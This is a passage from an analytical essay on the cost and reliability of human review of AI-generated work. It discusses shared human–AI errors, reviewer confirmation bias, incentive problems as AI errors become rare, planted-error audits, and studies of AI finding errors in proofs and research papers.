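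The audit can take a great deal of expert time. Amoei and colleagues suggest, as an example, rejecting an AI system if shared errors exceed 1.2 times the rate expected if errors were independent. If the estimate is too uncertain to tell, the hospital has to judge more cases or restrict its use of the system. An assistant and reviewer with independent errors would pass only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases and 60% of audits with 20,000. At 109 minutes per case, 20,000 cases would take over 36,000 hours, not counting the time needed to establish the correct answers. A looser threshold would take less time but let more shared errors through. Amoei and colleagues know of no hospital that has published such an audit.

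Studies also report that people and AI influence each other. In one trial, the AI repeated all of the clinician's diagnoses in 48% of sampled cases when it answered second, compared with 3% when it answered first. In another, wrong AI recommendations lowered physicians' accuracy by 14 to 18 percentage points, even though the physicians had completed 20 hours of training on AI.

*Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) gives a more hopeful account of AI as an additional check. People miss things because they are tired or distracted, and there is no reason for an AI to fail at the same moments. Their errors stay independent only while people keep checking for themselves, and the paper identifies uncritical deference to the AI as the most dangerous case.

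### Confirmation bias in reviewers

Reviewers can adopt a wrong answer even while they are trying to check it. In the first experiment in *Confirmation bias*, 192 people judged hard two-option questions with help from a version of GPT-4 that was right 75% of the time. They knew it was sometimes wrong. Half of them first read the model's arguments for both answers, which made them more accurate when the model was wrong, but not overall. Because the model was right three times as often as it was wrong, a three-point loss in accuracy on its right answers would cancel a nine-point gain on its wrong ones.

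In the second experiment, people became more confident in the model's answers, including the wrong ones, after researching them online, whether or not the model also guided their research. Unlike in Lijo's model, then, more checking time doesn't always help, because a reviewer may spend it looking for support for a wrong answer and become more confident in it.

The researchers also reanalyzed the more encouraging experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people with a chat assistant beat both the assistant and unaided people. On factual questions, participants who exchanged more than one message with the assistant were less likely to be right, though harder questions may have led to longer conversations. Much of the benefit may have come from participants answering on their own when they knew the answer and deferring to the assistant when they didn't. That strategy works as long as people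 know things the model doesn't, an advantage that shrinks as models improve.

People can defer to the AI even on cases chosen because it is unsure. In the study by Xu and colleagues, people who saw the AI's two most likely answers adopted its mistake more than half the time on the 76 low-confidence questions it got wrong. In Google DeepMind's fact-checking study, showing evidence without a verdict avoided this deference.

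### Why attention costs more as AI errs less

Suppose checking a draft takes effort worth $20 to the reviewer and catches 80% of errors. The employer can't see the effort, so it pays a bonus for every draft that turns out correct. If the AI errs on 10% of drafts, checking raises the chance of the bonus by eight percentage points, so the reviewer does better by approving everything unless the bonus is at least $250. If the AI errs on 1% of drafts, the bonus has to be at least $2,500.

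Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, professors at Wharton, call this the human-AI contracting paradox. According to an article from the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative, companies may respond by delaying better AI, using it unchecked, or even choosing a less reliable system that keeps people alert. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) proves a more general result. If pay is proportional to accuracy, the payment needed to sustain a given effort grows at least as fast as 1/p, where p is the AI's error rate. More complex rules can slow this growth, but under any rule based only on accuracy, the payment still rises without limit as p approaches zero.

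The proof assumes that employers can't see how much effort reviewers make, that reviewers respond only to money, and that they never have to pay for a mistake. But a lawyer who could lose a license has other reasons to read carefully, and an employer can sometimes see whether a reviewer opened the sources. In Lijo's model, checking also stops being worthwhile once errors are rare enough. The paradox matters most when a missed error harms the employer or the public far more than it harms the reviewer.

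Rare errors are also harder to notice, regardless of how much reviewers are paid. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) reports that people missed a larger share of targets when targets were less common. In one experiment where 10% of the items were targets, individuals missed more than half of the targets. Combining more people's judgments did not lower the miss rate, because most of them made the same mistake.

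### What the remedies cost in expert time

If reviewers judge every case before they see the assistant's advice, it can't influence their first verdict, but it also can't shorten their review. Amoei and colleagues recommend this order and would send disagreements to a second clinician. In their example, the clinician and the AI disagree on about 14% of cases, so the process takes 14% more expert time than a single review and 43% less than having two people review every case. If the second clinician were always right, errors would fall from 9.5% to 1.5%.

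A team that mainly wants to save time could have reviewers judge a random tenth of cases before seeing the assistant's advice, to measure how often the advice changes their minds. If the assistant normally saves 26% of their time, as in the Stanford court trial, the saving would fall to about 23%.

Using an assistant from another developer takes almost no expert time, but the evidence on whether it helps is mixed. *Verification Mirage* (2026) reports that every model tested on medical images was more likely to accept its own wrong answers than other models' wrong answers. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) found the largest gains when a model checked work from a different model family. Yet Hossain and colleagues found that strong judges from different companies were about as correlated as judges from the same one. These results are compatible, because an outside model may be less likely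 than the model that did the work to approve its mistakes, while a second outside model may add little to the first.

Strong and small models had a correlation of only 0.07, so adding small models provides more independent information. It can also lead to worse verdicts. In the table above, the three strongest judges beat the mixed panel of eleven. Small models are safer as a source of extra critiques, though people then have to spend time testing those critiques.

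Yin and colleagues propose keeping reviewers attentive by planting known errors in a small share of tasks and paying a bonus for each one the reviewer corrects. In the earlier example, if 5% of drafts contain a planted error, a bonus of $500 per catch makes checking worthwhile for the reviewer. The employer then pays an average of $20 per draft, no matter how rarely the AI itself makes errors. Planting errors also makes errors more common, which should help reviewers notice them.

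Reviewing the planted cases adds about 5% to expert time, or between five and six minutes for each 109-minute real judgment. The percentage stays the same as tasks get longer. The planted cases also let the team estimate how often reviewers miss such errors. If reviewers miss 20 of 100 planted errors, the estimated miss rate is accurate to within about eight percentage points, and the review takes 182 hours.

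The planted errors have to resemble real ones, or reviewers will learn to look only for the planted kind. Yin and colleagues suggest reusing past AI mistakes that people have corrected. These mistakes are realistic, but somebody caught all of them, so reusing them can't measure how often reviewers miss the faults that everyone overlooks.

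## Whether assistance is weakest on new and specialized tasks

AI assistance may help least with unfamiliar work, where a wrong judgment often matters most. Most measured savings come from routine material, such as debt suits and short factual sentences. A team can test its reviewers by planting past AI mistakes, but only if its new work resembles the old. For the first contract of its kind, the team has no record of similar mistakes to use.

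Suppose reviewers judge 100 pieces of AI work. Ninety are routine and take ten minutes each to review, and ten are unfamiliar and take two hours each. An assistant cuts the time for routine reviews by 80% but doesn't shorten the others. Review time falls by an average of 72% per piece, but total time falls by only 34%, from 35 hours to 23. The unfamiliar pieces' share of that time rises from 57% to 87%. Even if the routine reviews took no time, the unfamiliar ones would still take 20 hours.

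With task length doubling every six months and review time growing in proportion, a 72% saving would offset 11 months of growth, but a 34% saving would offset less than four. If unfamiliar cases rise from 10% to 20% of the total, the same assistant saves only 20% of review hours.

### Novelty, specialization and missing ground truth

A task is new if the AI's training data contained little like it. It is specialized if few people can judge it. It lacks ground truth if nobody yet knows the right answer. Tasks often have more than one of these properties, but not always. Applying an old rule in a small country's tax law is specialized but not new, and a forecast of next year's oil price lacks ground truth even though many people can assess the reasoning.

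Critiques are less reliable on new tasks because the assistant may apply a familiar pattern where it doesn't belong, and then miss the real fault or object to a sound step. Retrieval can make up for missing knowledge if someone has written the relevant documents. Confidence scores are harder to fix because teams set their thresholds using past cases. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes how a model can answer one question correctly and then be confidently wrong about a very similar-looking one.

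In specialized fields, few people can test an AI's critiques or label the cases needed to calibrate its confidence. The AI itself is not necessarily worse in these fields, since a model may have been trained on more of a small field's literature than most people working in it have read. Retrieval can find the right passage for a generalist, but the generalist may not know whether it applies. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (2025), which introduced a test of whether models can find real errors in scientific papers, recommends that a second expert check the errors a model flags in deeply specialized fields.

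If nobody knows the answer, retrieval can't find it, and nobody can count how often the AI's confident verdicts were right. Critiques can still work, because a contradiction or a counterexample exposes a fault without revealing the correct answer.

An AI reader's confidence scores may be of little use to a reviewer. In *Stratonovich Waves Driven by Space-Time Gaussian Noise* (2026), a paper of new mathematics, a GPT model edited the proofs for readability, and an AI reader from a different model family then went through them again. Its 58 reports covered 249 proofs in the final text. Every report stated high confidence, although for 14 proofs a later check confirmed only part of the report's reasoning. No report rated an individual proof either, so the scores could not help a person decide which proofs to read.

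### Consultants on a problem that GPT-4 handled badly

The best-known evidence for the worry is a 2023 paper, *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, which reports an experiment with 758 Boston Consulting Group employees. Some worked without AI, some had GPT-4, and some had GPT-4 plus a short introduction to writing prompts. About half of the employees developed ideas for a new product in a series of 18 tasks. Those with AI finished about 25% faster and completed 12% more tasks, and graders rated their work much higher.

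The other half had to recommend a business strategy based on figures and interviews. The researchers had deliberately chosen a problem beyond GPT-4's abilities.

| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and introduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct recommendations | 84% | 71% | 60% |
| Average time | 38 min | 31 min | 26 min |
| Rating for coherence (1 to 10) | 5.9 | 6.9 | 7.3 |
| Time per correct recommendation | 45 min | 44 min | 44 min |

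Across both AI groups, people with AI were 19 percentage points less likely to be right than people without it. The last row, calculated from the first two, shows that they produced correct recommendations at almost the same rate per hour as people without AI, but also produced more wrong ones. Graders who didn't know the right answer found the AI-assisted recommendations more coherent, even when only wrong ones were compared. A reviewer would therefore have had to catch more wrong recommendations that also seemed more coherent.

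The experiment is good evidence that people have trouble telling where AI will fail, but it doesn't show that novelty causes the failures, because the problem was a familiar kind of work for consultants. It also can't show how often such problems come up, since it used only one, picked because the AI would fail. The consultants were writing recommendations, not reviewing them, and GPT-4 is long out of date.

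Less skilled consultants also benefited more from assistance. According to the review *AI and jobs* (2025), consultants with below-average scores on an initial task improved by 43% on the product tasks, while those with above-average scores improved by 17%. Similarly, in Google DeepMind's fact-checking study, quotations stopped helping raters once they had practice. If this holds for reviewing in general, AI assistance will save the least time for the people a company relies on for its hardest judgments.

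### AI graders and university-level proofs

In a later study, *QEDBENCH*, Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues (2026) collected more than 1,300 AI-written proofs of 272 problems at the advanced undergraduate to early graduate level. They recruited 48 experts, all with at least doctoral coursework, to grade proofs in their own fields. The grading took over 1,000 hours, or about 45 minutes per proof. Seven AI models then graded the same proofs.

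The experts passed 67.7% of the proofs. GPT-5.2 Pro, whose grades were closest to the experts' in the most fields, passed 74.1%, including 38% of the proofs that the experts had failed. These figures imply that about one in six of the proofs it passed was flawed. A team that accepted the proofs it passed without expert review would save most of the expert time but would let those flawed proofs through. The most lenient grader, Llama 4 Maverick, passed about three-quarters of the flawed proofs.

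The AI graders' errors varied by field. In combinatorics, where a proof often has to construct a new object, they scored proofs too high, by as much as 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 1. In complex analysis, where many proofs follow a standard recipe, some graders scored proofs too low, by up to 0.15, apparently because they penalized steps that specialists take for granted. The 45 scientists who compared AI and human reviews of papers saw a similar weakness in the AI reviews, which often didn't reflect a field's norms.

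These problems came from textbooks and exams, so they were neither new nor very specialized. Gonzalez and colleagues also found that the models' own proofs scored only 0.017 higher on average for the 88 problems with a solution online than for 126 without one. This suggests that the kind of reasoning a problem requires matters more than whether its solution was available to learn from, although the comparison concerns writing proofs and not grading them.

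### Finding errors in research papers

Errors are harder for AI to find in research than in exercises. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) presents a checker that rewrites a proof as short modules, each with its own premises and conclusion, and examines them one at a time. Using GPT-5.4 mini and eight runs per proof, the checker found about 90% of the errors in AI-written solutions to competition problems. It found about 60% of 109 errors that researchers had later corrected in 100 of their own papers.

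Novelty may explain only part of that difference. Research papers are longer, and their authors had already missed the errors in them. A version with the stronger GPT-5.5 found 66% of the 24 errors that expert referees had identified in a small set of AI-written proofs of research problems, and 71% after repeated runs. On a single run, 23% of its objections matched nothing the referees had found, so a reviewer would spend some time checking false alarms.

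*Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026) compared astrophysics with machine learning by planting 357 errors across 30 papers, 15 from each field, all published after the models' training data ended. The table compares GPT-5.5, following long instructions, with the researchers' own system, Skepthical, which has to open and read the cited papers.

| Share of planted errors found | Astrophysics | Machine learning |
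|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, all errors | 61% | 81% |
| GPT-5.5, false claims about cited papers | 18% | 58% |
| Skepthical, all errors | 71% | 77% |
| Skepthical, false claims about cited papers | 47% | 53% |

GPT-5.5 seems to recall the machine learning literature well enough to detect many false citations without looking them up. It does not recall the astrophysics literature well enough to do this, but requiring it to retrieve sources makes up most of the difference. Optional retrieval did not help, because a coding agent that could have downloaded the cited papers never did.

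The gap between the fields is less certain than the table suggests. More of the false citations in machine learning were obvious to anyone with general knowledge of the field (14 of 45, compared with 4 of 45 in astrophysics), and a different AI model planted the errors in each field. With shorter instructions, GPT-5.5 found 69% of the errors in astrophysics and 76% in machine learning, narrowing the gap from 20 points to 7. When the leading systems objected to the mathematics in the original papers, however, they were wrong more often in machine learning, the more familiar field (67% of objections, compared with 30% in astrophysics). A reviewer in machine learning would therefore waste more time on each mathematical objection.

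A high detection rate can also require a lot of reading. In Litvak's test, GPT-5.5 wrote 512 comments on ten psychology papers to catch 71 planted errors. At three minutes per comment, checking them all would take more than two and a half hours per paper. Some of the other comments may have correctly identified faults in the original papers.

People and AI also find different errors in specialized work. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) tested models on papers about microbes that may cause cancer. A human evaluator had found four errors in how the papers presented their results, and no model found more than one of them. Three models found errors that the evaluator had missed, but two models also reported errors that did not exist. Such a model could improve an expert's accuracy, but the expert would still have to search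 the paper and would also have to check the model's claims.

### Errors that the experts had missed

Scores on real errors have risen quickly. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues, 2026) reports results on 29 mathematical errors that had led to corrections or retractions of 26 papers. The best result in 2025 was 21.1%. Gemini 3.1 Pro found 55.2% in a single pass. Google's tool found 89.7% with the same model, dividing each paper into parts and using more computation on the difficult ones. The 2025 result was graded more strictly, so it is not fully comparable with the other two, which share a grader.

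The extra computation helped with highly specialized material. In a paper on Banach spaces, a topic in advanced analysis, the single pass accepted a false claim, but the full tool constructed a counterexample that invalidated the main theorem. Jayaram and colleagues don't report how many false alarms the tool raised on these papers.

Google also offered an earlier version of the tool to authors before they submitted papers to two computer science conferences, STOC and ICML. That version reviewed more than 4,700 submissions.

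| Authors who answered the survey | STOC (theory) | ICML (machine learning) |
|---|---|---|
| Number of answers | 124 | 733 |
| Tool found a gap in the theory that took over an hour to fix | 12% | 35% |
| Feedback was mostly or entirely factual | 56% | 65% |

One author wrote that the tool had found a simple bug the team had missed for months, and that fixing it meant changing or adding seven or eight pages. The lower figures at STOC might mean the tool is less helpful on specialized theory. Jayaram and colleagues think the gaps differ because papers at ICML, which isn't a theory conference, are less rigorous to begin with. People who liked the tool may also have been more likely to answer.

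Authors can check criticism of their own paper faster than anyone else. A referee who received the same comments would first have to understand the argument, so the survey is weak evidence of how much time the tool would save referees. But when authors fix errors before submission, referees don't have to find them.

### New mathematics and the people who check it

In the First Proof project, mathematicians test AI on research problems that contributors have solved but not yet published, so the problems are new to AI but have known answers. Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *First Proof Second Batch*, report that in June, four AI systems between them solved seven of ten problems, needing at most minor corrections. The systems did best on problems that resembled published results. Three of them solved one problem by adapting a proof that its contributor had published for a similar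 question. However, one system solved a probability problem by a new route that impressed the referees.

The AI-written proofs tended to spell out the routine steps and pass quickly over the hardest ones, which the referees had to reconstruct themselves. Some cited papers that did not contain the claimed result. Thirty referees met for two days to grade 39 solutions. If they worked eight hours a day, that comes to about 12 expert hours per solution, divided between two or three people. The university-level proofs took about 45 minutes each.

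First Proof (2026) reports that by October, ProofCouncil, a system that combines several models, had solved nine of ten new problems, and GPT-6 Astra alone had solved seven. In June, ProofCouncil had solved seven and GPT-6 Astra's predecessor had solved five. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) warns against pooling the two rounds, because both the problems and the scoring had changed.

One change was a negative score for wrong answers, to encourage systems to give no answer instead. Wrong proofs were already a burden in the first round, when the models solved perhaps eight problems but also produced "thousands and thousands of pages of garbage", according to a mathematician quoted in Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*. Review remains difficult even when the mathematics is right. In October, referees judged the citations adequate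 in only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions.

When nobody knows the answer, experts can't compare the AI's proof with their own. *ProofCouncil* (2026) describes an open problem that one of the system's developers submitted. Three outside specialists judged the AI's result new and its argument probably correct. The developer and the specialists then verified most of the proof together, so a single result took time from four experts. If someone can state the result formally, machine checking can replace most of that work.

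AI also succeeds less often on problems nobody has solved. Leech and colleagues note that OpenAI's October papers cover 372 of about 4,000 open problems the company gave its model. OpenAI says the model fully solved 63% of the 372 and solved special cases of another 27%. In *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), a test with 68 open conjectures, GPT-6 Astra resolved two and four other leading models resolved none.

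### Is the weak region shrinking or moving?

In any fixed set of tasks, the share that AI does poorly is shrinking fast. In 2025, models could find only a fifth of the errors in published mathematics. Newer systems find most of them, and the problems that today's best models can't solve include some that mathematicians have failed to solve for decades.

But the tasks change too. First Proof allowed problems with solutions of up to five pages in the first round, eight in the second and twelve in the third. For the second round, it kept only problems that several leading models had failed in preliminary tests. Businesses have a similar incentive to give AI harder work once it can do the easier work. Models did worse on the longer of OpenAI's professional tasks. In Liang's model of the Novelty Bottleneck, people have to make every decision that the AI can't predict.

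Tasks that are hard for both an assistant and the system it checks also produce the most errors and take up the most expert time. But finding a fault can be easier than doing the work correctly, and Google's tool found faults in new research that specialists had written and checked. Assistance can therefore help on tasks somewhat beyond what AI can reliably do on its own, but the evidence doesn't show that it helps enough to keep review time from rising.

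None of these studies timed experts with and without an assistant on both routine and unfamiliar reviews. The detection rates suggest that assistance is improving for both kinds of review, but the First Proof grading suggests that new work still takes many expert hours. Together, the results suggest that assistance is more likely to remain weaker on whichever tasks are new than to overcome that weakness soon.

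A few new tasks can cancel a large improvement. In the example of 100 reviews, the assistant brought the average down to 13.8 minutes per judgment. Suppose a better assistant cuts the time for half of the unfamiliar reviews by 80%, which lowers the average to nine minutes. If the team then gives AI five more tasks that are unfamiliar even to the new assistant, and each takes two hours to review, the average rises to 14.3 minutes, slightly more than before the improvement.
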